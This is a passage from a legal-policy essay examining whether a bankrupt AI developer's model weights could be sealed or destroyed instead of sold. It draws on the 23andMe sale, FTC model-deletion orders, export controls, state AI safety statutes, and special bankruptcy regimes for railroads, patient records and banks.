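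Walsh relied on older cases to conclude that the company must comply. In *Board of Trade v. Johnson* (1924), the Supreme Court held that a trustee could not sell a seat on a commodities exchange without following the exchange's rules. In *In re Schauer* (1987), a trustee tried to sell certificates in a farm cooperative without its board's consent. The Eighth Circuit, whose decisions bind Missouri's bankruptcy courts, found nothing in section 363 or section 704 that expressly authorized the sale. Other courts have since applied the same principle to state statutes, such as those that forbid selling a lawsuit. Walsh added that otherwise a trustee could ignore the laws on selling firearms, controlled drugs and human organs.

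23andMe accepted the general rule but argued for an exception for personal data. Under section 363(b)(1), if a company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer customers' personal information, the estate can sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it. The court can approve the sale only after an independent review and a finding that nobody has shown a breach of other law. The company reasoned that because only the court-approval option mentions other law, a sale that its policy allowed could go ahead regardless of other law.

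Walsh rejected this reading. The provision limits the power to sell, so satisfying it does not excuse the estate from other rules. A House committee report on the 2005 amendment also stated that it "does not preempt applicable nonbankruptcy law". Under the company's theory, a business could avoid a state privacy statute by publishing a loose enough policy.

By the same reasoning, if a state made it illegal for anyone to transfer a model that could help people build biological weapons, a bankrupt developer would have to obey. Creditors could not avoid the law by citing the duty to maximize value. But a law that took the weights away from a developer *because* it had gone bankrupt would probably fail under section 363(l).

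State law may be less able to block a transfer under a Chapter 11 plan than an auction. Section 1123(a), which lists what a plan must contain, applies "notwithstanding any otherwise applicable nonbankruptcy law". Walsh noted that the Third and Fourth Circuits have read these words as overriding restrictions on transfer that might have blocked an ordinary sale. The Ninth Circuit reads them as overriding only laws that relate to a company's financial condition. In Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, a state ban on transferring a model might therefore block an auction but not a transfer under a plan. Judges would probably hesitate to let a plan override a safety law, since the Third Circuit's case concerned contract terms in insurance policies.

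### How 23andMe complied without asking for consent

Walsh approved the sale because he found that its structure did not violate the state laws. 23andMe would move its business and data into a new subsidiary and then sell that subsidiary to TTAM.

Walsh accepted that moving the data was a transfer, but he read the statutes as not requiring consent when the recipient was a wholly owned subsidiary that would carry on the same business. Otherwise, a testing company could not reorganize without writing to every customer. In his reading, selling the subsidiary did not require consent either, because the statutes did not restrict who could own a testing company. The states replied that the result was the same as selling the data directly to TTAM, which their laws would have covered more clearly. Walsh called neither side's argument preposterous, but he applied the statutes as written.

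The circumstances also favored approval. The price was almost six times the opening bid. The main creditors were customers whose data the hackers had obtained, and they had little other prospect of compensation. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and add protections, including a ban on sharing personal information with insurance companies. If Walsh had insisted on consent, the company could have issued new shares to TTAM through a Chapter 11 plan, and the data would never have left the company. The company estimated that such a plan would cost the estate at least $20 million, and customers would not have received the added protections.

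A developer's estate could use the same structure if a state required a permit to transfer weights but not to buy a company that owned them. The estate could put the weights in a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary. To prevent this, the state would have to write the restriction to cover changes in the company's ownership, or to regulate whoever runs the model.

California tried to delay the closing while it appealed. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Judge Denies California Bid to Pause State Data Transfer* (2025) reports that Walsh refused, finding that the appeal would likely fail on standing alone. Rule 2018 lets a state attorney general speak for consumers in a bankruptcy but not appeal on their behalf. According to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update*, a federal district court paused the sale for a few days, but that court and the Eighth Circuit then declined to extend the pause, and the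 sale closed.

Walsh wrote that reasonable people might want to prohibit all sales of genetic data, but that the decision belonged to legislators, who "have not taken such a firm stance". Laura Coordes, a bankruptcy scholar quoted in OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025), pointed to the lack of laws protecting genetic privacy. Model weights have even less protection, with no equivalent of the five states' consent requirement that 23andMe had to work around.

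### The privacy ombudsman

A *consumer privacy ombudsman* carries out the independent review in section 363(b)(1). Under section 332, the US Trustee appoints the ombudsman on the court's order, at least seven days before the sale hearing. The ombudsman can tell the judge how the sale would affect customers' privacy, what it would cost them and what alternatives would do less harm, but cannot veto the sale.

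The ombudsman in the 23andMe case, Washington University in St. Louis law professor Neil Richards, could not conclude that the sale was consistent with the company's privacy policies or complied with state law. He recommended that the company ask every customer for consent. If it did not, he recommended letting TTAM take possession of the data but not use a customer's data until that customer agreed. He also wanted TTAM to accept a duty not to use the data against customers' best interests.

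His second suggestion resembles a temporary freeze. A court could in principle approve a sale on condition that the buyer keep the weights sealed until a safety agency approved their use. But Walsh declined to impose either consent requirement, partly because TTAM might have refused to close at the agreed price. A buyer of weights would have even more reason to refuse, because it might never get permission to use them. Walsh also rejected the proposed duty to customers. He asked who would decide what the duty required and who could sue to enforce it, and said he had no power to create the necessary institutions.

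The most promising passage for a safety campaigner is a footnote in which Walsh wrote that a company's refusal to consider privacy could at some point show a lack of sound business judgment. He added that he was confident a bankruptcy court could prevent "a miscarriage of justice", but he did not explore the limits of that power because the facts did not require it. A judge who believed a sale would put many lives at risk might rely on that power, although the buyer and creditors would certainly appeal.

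The Code requires an ombudsman only when the estate wants to sell consumers' personal information, such as names and contact details, in a way that the company's own policy forbids. If a developer sold only the weights of a frontier model and kept its customer records, section 363(b)(1) would not require a review. A judge can ask for one anyway, but the ombudsman's role under the statute is to advise on privacy, and the Code provides no equivalent adviser on whether a model is dangerous.

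### Managing the estate and selling it

The states also relied on section 959(b) of title 28 of the U.S. Code, which requires a trustee or debtor in possession to "manage and operate" property according to state law. Walsh held that this did not apply, because managing property is different from selling it outside the ordinary course of business, which section 363 governs.

The distinction weakens Hampson's argument that a benefit corporation's public mission continues to bind it in bankruptcy. Even if section 959(b) required a trustee to keep a model secure during the case, it would not, on Walsh's reading, require the trustee to refuse a buyer who planned to release it. Section 959(b) would still apply to a developer that kept serving customers while it looked for a buyer. If state law required the developer to report safety incidents, it would have to keep reporting them in bankruptcy.

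### Regulators can forbid conduct but not collect money

Section 362(b)(4) exempts governments from the automatic stay when they enforce their police or regulatory power, which includes protecting public health and safety. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived legal manual *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* describes two tests that courts use. The first is whether the government is protecting the public or its own financial interest. The second is whether the proceeding carries out public policy or settles private rights. The harm does not have to be imminent, and the exception can apply even after the company has stopped doing business.

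The exception lets a government enforce an order but not collect a money judgment. The Senate report quoted in *Sam Daily Realty, Inc. v. Department of Commerce & Consumer Affairs* explains that the company's assets are a fund for all its creditors, and that a government that collected on its own would take more than its share. The government can still ask a court to decide how much the company owes and then file a claim for that amount.

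Obeying an order may also cost the estate money. In *Penn Terra*, the Third Circuit let Pennsylvania enforce an environmental cleanup order against a bankrupt company despite that cost (Lexplug, *Penn Terra Ltd. v. Department of Environmental Resources*). By contrast, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey found in 2024 that a state environmental agency had violated the stay, because the exception no longer covered its actions after it had won a money judgment. In *In re Black Diamond Energy* (2025), a federal court in Pennsylvania again considered the limits of the exception. Kotler and Heaton (2026) give the lesson of that case in their title, *Stay Doesn’t Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions*.

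Suppose a state attorney general proved that a bankrupt developer's model broke state law, and won a $200 million penalty and an order that nobody may run the model. The penalty would be a claim on the estate, ranked low in Chapter 7, but the order would take effect at once. A model worth $400 million to a buyer who could run it might then be worth almost nothing, and the trustee would lose little by sealing it. The duty to maximize value only requires the trustee to get the best lawful price.

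A state can also threaten penalties for the sale itself. California told Walsh that it could seek a civil penalty for each customer whose data 23andMe transferred without consent, and that these penalties might consume money meant for creditors. Walsh found no violation, so he did not have to consider whether they would. But courts often treat penalties for an estate's own misconduct as a cost of the case, payable before unsecured creditors. A trustee who expected large penalties would have a financial reason not to sell.

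Bankruptcy judges have some power to protect the estate from regulators. The U.S. Department of Justice manual cites *In re Hunt* (1988), in which the automatic stay did not cover a commodities regulator's action for penalties. The judge halted the action anyway under the court's general powers, because it was expensive and distracting and the debtors were unlikely to repeat the conduct. That reasoning would be less persuasive if a buyer was about to start running a dangerous model.

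A larger difficulty is that the exception gives regulators no new powers. In the manual's examples, the Federal Aviation Administration revoked a bankrupt airline's operating certificate, and the Labor Department went to court to stop a company from selling goods made by underpaid workers. Both agencies were enforcing statutes that already applied. An AI developer in the United States has no operating certificate that an agency could revoke. An attorney general could try a general law, such as public nuisance law, but would need to convince a court that the particular model was likely to cause harm.

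### Orders to destroy a model

The model-destruction orders that the states cited in the Character.AI case came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. Such an order would cause a freeze if it covered every copy of the model.

The best-known example is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, part of a 2021 settlement, gave the company 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information and to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had. According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), earlier FTC orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data. The FTC's acting chair compared the new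 remedy to making a company give up money it had earned by deception.

In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The order, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), required WW to destroy any model developed even partly with the data. If a regulator applied that wording to a frontier model, the whole model could have to be destroyed because of a small amount of unlawfully collected data. No regulator has tried this, and a court might well consider it disproportionate to destroy a model worth billions of dollars over a tiny fraction of its training data.

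The FTC has also used this remedy against bankrupt companies. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm already in Chapter 7, to destroy Facebook users' data and any algorithms derived from it. The company did not contest the case. In December 2023, during its first bankruptcy, Rite Aid agreed to delete the images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed with them. The FTC said the order would take effect only after the bankruptcy court, among others, approved it.

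Rite Aid's creditors had little reason to object to its settlement with the FTC, because the company sold medicines, not facial recognition. An AI developer's creditors would fight a settlement that destroyed its main asset, and a trustee could hardly recommend one unless the FTC was very likely to win in court. Without a settlement, the FTC would have to prove its case, while the estate could be ready to sell the model within 60 to 90 days.

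Whether an order would bind a buyer depends partly on when it was issued. If the FTC had ordered a developer to destroy a model before it went bankrupt, the estate would still have to comply, because the order governs conduct and is not a debt. The trustee should therefore have no model to sell. If the trustee sold it anyway, the FTC could rely on the order's wording. The Everalbum order, for example, binds the company's "successors and assigns" and anyone who knows of the order and acts with the company. It also required Everalbum to notify the FTC within 14 days of any bankruptcy filing, which would give the agency a chance to object before a sale.

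A buyer could reply that it had bought the weights free and clear. That argument seems weak against an order to destroy the weights, but stronger if the FTC had only started an investigation. The agency would then have to bring a new case against the buyer and show that the buyer itself was breaking the law. Walsh made the related point that TTAM would remain subject to the privacy statutes, including any passed later, whatever the sale order provided.

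The FTC has become less willing to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador called deletion one of "the more extreme measures", although he did not rule it out. On the same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that did not require it to delete any data. Clarifai, an AI company that had received about 3 million of the site's photos in 2014, later deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. In another sign of its priorities, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr in December 2025, on the ground that the case unduly burdened AI innovation, according to *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From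 The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026).

Even an agency that favored deletion would be applying a rule about how a company obtained its data. These precedents would give it no basis for ordering the deletion of an extremely dangerous model trained entirely on lawful data. A developer that had misused customers' photos might have to destroy a harmless model, and could then train a replacement on data it was allowed to use.

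### Foreign buyers and rival developers

National security law comes closer to addressing dangerous capabilities, but it mainly governs who gets the model. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created export classification 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporters would have needed a license to send those weights to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091.

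An estate therefore no longer needs a license to export weights merely because of how much computing went into the model. It still cannot sell to sanctioned buyers, and general controls on exports for weapons programs also apply.

The November rule might discourage some foreign bidders by limiting their access to chips. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the center provides companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, with the computing power of more than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A Chinese buyer could run a model on fewer chips than that, but it would have trouble renting enough abroad to train a successor.

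BIS can also restrict an individual model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

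The government had used a directive to stop the deployment of Anthropic's models, without a new statute or a trial. It could presumably send a similar directive to a bankrupt developer. It would have a firmer legal basis for restricting a sale, because sending someone the weights is more clearly an export than letting them use a model over the internet. But the directive did not require Anthropic to destroy or seal anything. An American company could still have bought the models if it kept them from its foreign employees and customers. Even that restriction might not have applied to the buyer until the government sent it a separate directive, because this one was addressed to Anthropic.

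The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that would give a foreign buyer control of a US business, and the president can block them. A 2018 statute confirmed that the committee can review deals arising from a bankruptcy. Its authority is less certain if the buyer takes only the weights, without staff, customers or a brand, because the weights alone may not count as a business.

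The usual effect of review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is to change the buyer or remove part of the deal. When the Chinese company Wanxiang bought the bankrupt battery maker A123 Systems in 2013, the committee cleared the purchase, but A123's US military contracts went to an American firm. If the president blocked a foreign bid for a frontier model, the estate would turn to the next bidder, probably at a lower price.

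The antitrust agencies can also challenge a large developer's purchase of a failed rival, although the Bankruptcy Code shortens the initial waiting period for their review to 15 days. Courts are more likely to allow a merger if the company being bought would otherwise fail and has no other suitable buyer. If the agencies won, the estate would have to find a buyer with a smaller market share, which could also run the model.

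### AI safety statutes

The laws that deal directly with frontier AI do not forbid a sale either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. The statute does not require anyone to get permission before selling or running a model.

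SB 53 might require an estate to publish a report before selling an unreleased model, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. The report would give the public some information about the model, but the requirement would not stop the sale. The main sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the value of a frontier model.

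SB 53 might not cover the new owner, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A rival laboratory would normally qualify already, but an investment fund that bought finished weights and only ran them could argue that it had not trained anything. That argument would be weaker if the fund trained the model further, since the law counts later training toward the computing threshold.

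New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to opponents of a sale. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it treated a buyer of all the rights in a model as its developer. An estate could still have sold a dangerous model, but the buyer could not lawfully have released it, so bidders would have offered much less. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's disclosure rules.

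Congress has not passed a comparable statute. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing program. If enacted, it would presumably apply to a buyer who deployed a failed company's model as well as to the original developer.

The fifth premise is therefore too broad as a claim about bankruptcy, because outside law binds the estate and can make a model impossible to sell. It is still mostly right about the law in December 2026. An American buyer with lawful plans could probably acquire a frontier model trained on lawful data, however dangerous the model was. A legislature could change that despite the duty to creditors, since a trustee has no duty to make an illegal sale. The main obstacle to a freeze is that no rule prohibits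 selling or running such a model.

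## Whether the work stops, with or without a sale

The sixth premise is that the buyer carries the work on, but the work doesn't necessarily end if nobody buys. A developer with no money and no buyer will stop training and switch off its service. However, when a bankruptcy ends without a sale, normally no one is responsible for sealing or destroying the weights.

### Abandoned weights

The U.S. Code's *Abandonment of property of the estate* (2023) lets a trustee, after notice and a hearing, give up property that is "burdensome to the estate" or of "inconsequential value and benefit" to it. A creditor can also ask the court to order this. Weights could qualify if the model were obsolete, if storing them securely cost more than anyone would bid, or if a lender would take the whole sale price.

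Abandoned property normally goes back to the company, although the Senate report on the section says it may go to anyone with a right to possess it, such as a lender. When the court closes the case, the company also gets back, without a hearing, any property that it listed in its filings and the trustee had not dealt with. Unlisted property stays in the estate. If a developer listed its main model but forgot a copy on a backup server, that copy would belong to an estate that no longer had an active trustee.

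The company that gets the weights back is usually an empty shell with no staff or money. The U.S. Department of Justice tells trustees to change the locks and hire guards when property appears to have value, so a trustee who considered a model worthless would have little reason to keep paying for its security. Trustees are also not used to guarding property that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal. Hazard warned them not to keep estate property in their car trunks, because thieves had taken some of it.

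What happens next depends on who has copies of the weights. Cloud companies commonly delete the contents of a closed account after a set period, which could destroy the weights by accident. But a former engineer or a licensed customer might have another copy, and no one would be paid to check whether they do.

Abandonment removes one obstacle to a freeze, because the old directors would control the weights again without having to manage them for an estate, and could delete them without asking the bankruptcy court. If the model was nearly worthless, creditors would have little reason to sue. Deletion would work only if some directors were still in place and no lender had a lien on the weights. Abandonment also would not help with a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, because a trustee would abandon one only if the debts against it exceeded its value.

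In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. The trustee had abandoned a site in New York that held leaking containers of toxic oil, withdrawing the guards and shutting down the fire-suppression system. The Court called this limit on abandonment narrow and excluded speculative future violations. Opponents of abandoning a model would therefore need a safety law that covered stored weights, and evidence of an imminent danger. If they had both, a judge might make secure storage or deletion a condition of abandonment.

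### Foreclosure by a lender

A lender with a lien on the weights may not want to wait for the trustee. The automatic stay prevents it from foreclosing, but under section 362(d) of the Bankruptcy Code the court must lift the stay if the lender shows "cause", which includes a lack of *adequate protection* for its interest in the collateral. The court must also lift the stay if the company has no equity in the collateral and does not need it for an effective reorganization. The Supreme Court explained in *United Savings Association v. Timbers* (1988) that a company has no equity when the debt exceeds the collateral's value.

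The procedure favors the lender. The stay ends 30 days after the lender's request unless the judge extends it. The lender has to prove only that the company has no equity in the collateral, and whoever opposes the request has to prove everything else.

Suppose a model worth $400 million secures a loan of $300 million, and its price falls by 5 percent a month, the rate in the earlier auction example. At first the extra $100 million protects the lender. After six months the model is worth about $294 million, so the company has no equity in it. In Chapter 7 the company is not reorganizing, so the court would have to let the lender foreclose. In Chapter 11 the company could reply that it needed the model to reorganize, but it could hardly argue this if it planned to seal the model.

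The lender could also argue that it lacked adequate protection. A lender lacks protection if the stay is causing its collateral to lose value, but not merely because it has to wait, according to *Chapter 4 Adequate Protection*, a legal text on secured creditors. The estate can respond by paying the lender for the loss. A House report suggests periodic cash payments for property that depreciates at a fairly steady rate. In the example, the payments would start at about $15 million a month once the model was worth less than the loan. A developer that had sealed its only product would have no revenue to make these payments.

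Lifting the stay lets the lender foreclose under state law, though, as Hazard notes, it does not itself remove the weights from the estate. The lender wants its money back, so it will normally sell or license the weights, or take them in place of the debt and look for a buyer later. It does not need a bankruptcy judge's approval for that sale, and the Code does not require a privacy ombudsman to review it. The attorneys general who objected to the Character.AI sale did so at a hearing that the bankruptcy process provided. If a lender had foreclosed instead, they would probably have had to file their own lawsuit.

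### Dismissal and temporary operation

The court can also dismiss the case, for example if the estate cannot pay to continue it. The company then gets its property back and the stay ends. Lenders can foreclose, other creditors can resume their lawsuits, and management can sell the weights without a bankruptcy judge's permission.

After dismissal, the managers could also delete the weights. They would have to act before a creditor obtained a court order, and they would risk a lawsuit if the model was still valuable. Dismissal therefore gives the board more freedom than it had in bankruptcy, whether it wants to freeze the work or sell to the first buyer with cash.

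A Chapter 7 trustee needs the court's permission to keep the service running temporarily. The U.S. Code's *Authorization to operate business* (2024) allows this only if continued operation is good for the estate and consistent with an orderly liquidation. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chapter 7 Monthly Operating Reports*, trustees are to consult the US Trustee before asking the court, and to file monthly reports that include bank statements and an account of the operations.

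The Senate report's example is a watch company with a stock of movements and cases. Its trustee could have them assembled into finished watches, which would sell for much more than the parts. Similarly, an AI developer might file for bankruptcy a few weeks before a long training run ends. If finishing the run would cost $20 million and raise the model's price from $100 million to $200 million, the trustee would have a good argument for finishing it, provided someone would lend the $20 million. The liquidation would then produce a more capable model than the company had when it failed.

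### Running a model and building the next one

After a sale, the buyer needs only a small team of engineers to keep the existing model running. Building a better one takes a larger research team, much more computing power, and enough money to pay for both until the new model brings in revenue. The sixth premise is much more likely to hold for running the model than for further research.

Bankruptcy tends to break up the research team. Employees' shares become worthless, their jobs are uncertain, and competitors offer them better pay. The estate can offer bonuses to people who stay, although the Bankruptcy Code limits the bonuses that executives can receive. Disney hired most of Character.AI's staff, so a buyer of the platform could run its models but would have to recruit most of a research team to develop them much further.

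The company's access to computing power also ends when it stops paying for it or when the estate rejects the contract. A buyer without its own data centers would have to negotiate a new contract, perhaps in competition with larger AI companies. The negotiation could delay a new model by months even if the buyer had the weights on the first day.

If the developer failed during a boom, other developers would probably hire its researchers within weeks, and the cloud company would rent the chips it had used to another customer. The failure would end one company's research program without much reducing the total amount of AI research. If the developer failed in a general collapse of AI investment, its rivals might also be cutting staff and computing, and AI research as a whole could slow, but because of the shortage of money rather than anything the bankruptcy court did.

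### The license-and-hire deals of 2024

Three deals in 2024 show how another company can license an AI developer's technology and hire its key people without a bankruptcy. In March, Microsoft licensed the models of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and hired most of its staff, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. In June, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, which was building AI agents, and hired its chief executive, David Luan. In August, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) puts Google's license fee at $2.7 billion.

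All three startups survived, but with much smaller ambitions. Inflection and Adept turned from building frontier models to selling products to businesses, and Character.AI said it would make more use of other companies' models alongside its own. The people who left continued frontier research. Google made Shazeer a technical lead of its Gemini models, Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI division, and Amazon gave Luan a new research lab.

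These deals suggest that a developer can lose its independence without slowing the field, and that large companies will pay a great deal for researchers. They are weaker evidence about bankruptcy, because the buyers chose teams they wanted at a time when money was plentiful. A team whose model had just caused a disaster might have more trouble finding a new employer.

They also show that a failing developer can lose its most valuable people, and license out its technology, before any court is involved. Disney's agreement to recruit Character.AI's staff likewise came more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing. The Justice Department's handbook explains that a trustee can sometimes undo a transfer the company made for too little in return in the two years before it filed. But a trustee could not use this power to order researchers back to their old jobs, and cancelling a license would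 not remove what the licensee had already learned from the technology.

### What a richer rival could do

A sale could even speed up the work. A large technology company could afford the kind of development costs that Character.AI blamed for its failure, and it would already have researchers and data centers. It could train the weights further, use the model's answers to train its own models, or study the code and records for methods it had not tried. Records of failed experiments could also save it the cost of repeating them.

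A rival six months behind the failed developer could catch up almost at once by buying the weights, while one already ahead would learn little from a weaker model and might care more about the data and the staff. A sale to a wealthy company that was trailing might therefore do the most to advance the frontier, because the leaders would then face another strong competitor.

The estate might sell training data even if it could not sell the weights. Jones notes that Character.AI offered its training datasets as well as its models. AI developers also buy data from failed companies that never had a model, partly to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practice office tasks. Gizmodo reports that SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, began helping them license their source code, documents, emails and Slack messages.

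*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that SimpleClosure has handled more than 150 deals through its marketplace and expects to return over $10 million to startups by the end of 2026. In one deal, the founder of a failed crypto startup received about $25,000 for its code. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok model.

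The largest known purchase came out of a bankruptcy. Spirit Airlines shut down in May 2026, and Google offered $10 million for the airline's data, including about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, outbidding the AI data company Mercor. The flight attendants' union and 121 federal lawmakers objected. Google then agreed to exclude medical, disciplinary and some other records, and to let an independent assessor check that the rest no longer identified employees. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale in November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

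An AI developer's records would probably be more useful to Google than an airline's emails. If a court froze only the weights, the estate would still have a duty to get what it could for the data and code. Selling them would reduce creditors' losses from the freeze, but it could also help a rival reproduce the frozen model.

Some failed AI companies have little valuable AI to sell. Chafetz and colleagues cite reporting that Builder.ai's supposed AI may have been programmers doing the tasks by hand. They warn that other companies may discover in bankruptcy that their AI assets are worth much less than expected.

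### How quickly the weights lose value

If a model's price fell by 5 percent a month, as the earlier examples assume, it would fall by 46 percent in a year and about 71 percent in two.

Character.AI's technology seems to have lost value much faster. Google's fee in 2024 was about 60 times the $44.7 million in cash that the winning bidders offered for the platform, the models and the technology license in 2026. This comparison exaggerates how fast the weights themselves lost value, because Google's deal also brought back two prominent researchers, and by 2026 Character.AI faced lawsuits and had lost most of its remaining staff.

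A model can remain dangerous after its price falls. If it could help someone break into a computer network when it was new, it could still do so two years later, although defenders might have fixed some of the weaknesses by then. Meanwhile, more models become able to do the same thing. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, anyone can download it, and freezing the failed developer's copy achieves very little.

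The best open-weight models have generally trailed the leading closed models by months rather than years. Suppose the gap is nine months, and a developer has the most capable model in the world when it files for bankruptcy. If the estate sells the weights three months later, the buyer gets a model about six months ahead of anything the public can use freely. A freeze would deny the buyer that lead. If the developer was six months behind the leader when it filed, open-weight models would catch up at about the time of the sale, and a freeze would make almost no difference to what people could do with AI.

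These figures apply to general ability. A model may have a specialized skill that open-weight developers cannot easily reproduce, perhaps because it was trained on biological data that only a few laboratories have. Such a model could remain dangerous for years after its commercial value had fallen.

### Which sales would matter most

A sale would do the most to advance AI if the failed developer was at or near the frontier, had kept its weights secret, and sold them to a company that was behind but could afford to train a successor. The effect would be larger if the buyer also hired the research team. A developer like this would normally attract investors or a merger offer before it ran out of money, so the most likely cause of its bankruptcy might be a sudden liability, such as claims from an AI disaster.

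Selling an application company that rents its model from a vendor would have little effect, as would selling weights that anyone can already download. Selling a developer of closed models that had fallen well behind would matter almost as little. The buyer might keep a useful product running, but frontier development would continue at the same pace either way.

A specialized and dangerous model is a separate case, because a buyer could misuse it as it is, without doing any research, even if all the developer's researchers had left. A small company might train such a model and sell it for a few million dollars without attracting the attention that a frontier developer's bankruptcy would.

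## Rules and contracts that would allow a freeze

Maximizing value for creditors is the default in bankruptcy, but Congress has made exceptions for several kinds of business whose failure affects many people outside the case, including railroads, hospitals, charities, banks and insurers. None of these exceptions mentions AI, but they suggest what a law allowing a freeze might look like.

### Railroads

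When a railroad goes bankrupt, some towns may lose their only freight service. Section 1165 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code therefore tells the court and the trustee to consider the public interest as well as the interests of the company, its creditors and its owners (*Protection of the public interest*, Justia, 2023). Under Section 1170, a court may let a railroad abandon a line only if abandonment would benefit the estate or is essential to a plan, and is also "consistent with the public interest" (*Title 11, §1170*, PolicyRisk), so a judge can refuse to let the railroad close a loss-making line even when closing it would be best for creditors.

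The railroad rules also require input from people who understand the industry. The US Trustee chooses the trustee from the Secretary of Transportation's list. If closing a line would normally need approval from the federal railroad regulator, the trustee must apply for it, and the judge can set a deadline for the regulator's report. Affected shippers and communities receive notice. Congress could similarly have a safety agency examine a bankrupt developer's model before the sale hearing.

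Copying the railroad rules word for word would not produce a freeze, however. Section 1165 applies only to certain other railroad provisions, not to section 363. An AI version would have to cover section 363 sales, because that is how an estate would most likely sell its weights. Section 1173 also requires a plan to give each creditor at least as much as they would receive if the railroad's operating lines were sold. If an AI version kept that requirement, sealing a $400 million model would still require someone to provide most of the $400 million.

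Congress also wrote these rules to keep trains running. A judge told only to consider the public interest might decide that hospitals and power companies needed the model to stay in service. Congress would therefore have to name sealing as an option in the statute and specify which dangers justify it.

### Patient records

Section 351 goes further and requires a trustee to destroy property. It applies when a bankrupt health care business cannot afford to store its patients' records as the law requires. Under the U.S. Code's *Disposal of patient records* (2019), the trustee must publish a notice giving patients and insurers 365 days to claim the records. The trustee then offers any unclaimed records to federal agencies, which may refuse them. If nobody takes the records, the trustee must shred or burn the paper ones and destroy the electronic ones "so that those records cannot be retrieved".

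Trustees seem to have used section 351 very little since Congress enacted it in 2005. The law firm Farrell Fritz's *Is the Bankruptcy Code Provision on Disposal of Patient Records Useless?* blames the procedure, which probably costs more than storing the records would. Weights would be easier to deal with, since a trustee would not have to track down thousands of patients.

A rule like section 351 of the Bankruptcy Code, which governs the disposal of patient records, would suit a model that nobody wants to buy. At present a trustee can abandon such a model to a company that has no money to guard it. Congress could instead require the trustee to offer the weights to a federal agency and, if the agency declined, to delete every copy the estate controlled. But section 351 deals with records that cost money to keep and that the estate generally cannot sell, so it doesn't address the objections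 of creditors who expect $400 million for a model.

### Banks and insurers

Section 109 keeps banks and insurance companies out of Chapter 7 and, with narrow exceptions, Chapter 11. When an insured bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) usually takes it over and often sells it to a healthy bank within days. State officials wind up failed insurers. Congress could exclude frontier developers from ordinary bankruptcy in the same way and give a public receiver the power to seal their weights. New Consensus proposes a receiver with a similar structure but the opposite purpose, to turn a failed institution into a public utility.

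A public receiver could still be required to put money first. The FDIC must normally resolve a failed bank in whichever way costs its insurance fund least, so Congress would have to give a receiver for AI developers different instructions.

Experience with banks also suggests that a special procedure can go unused. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large financial institutions to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure, and gave the FDIC a new power to liquidate firms considered too big to fail. Zhang (2026) observes in the Iowa Law Review that institutions and regulators spent a great deal of time preparing for both. Yet nobody seemed to use either during the panic of March 2023, which began with a run on Silicon Valley Bank. A receiver for AI developers might go decades without a case and then have to improvise.

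Silicon Valley Bank's failure also shows that an exclusion from bankruptcy has to cover the company that holds the weights. Regulators seized the bank, but its parent company was not a bank and filed for Chapter 11. If a developer kept its weights in an affiliate that the statute did not cover, an ordinary bankruptcy court could still approve their sale.

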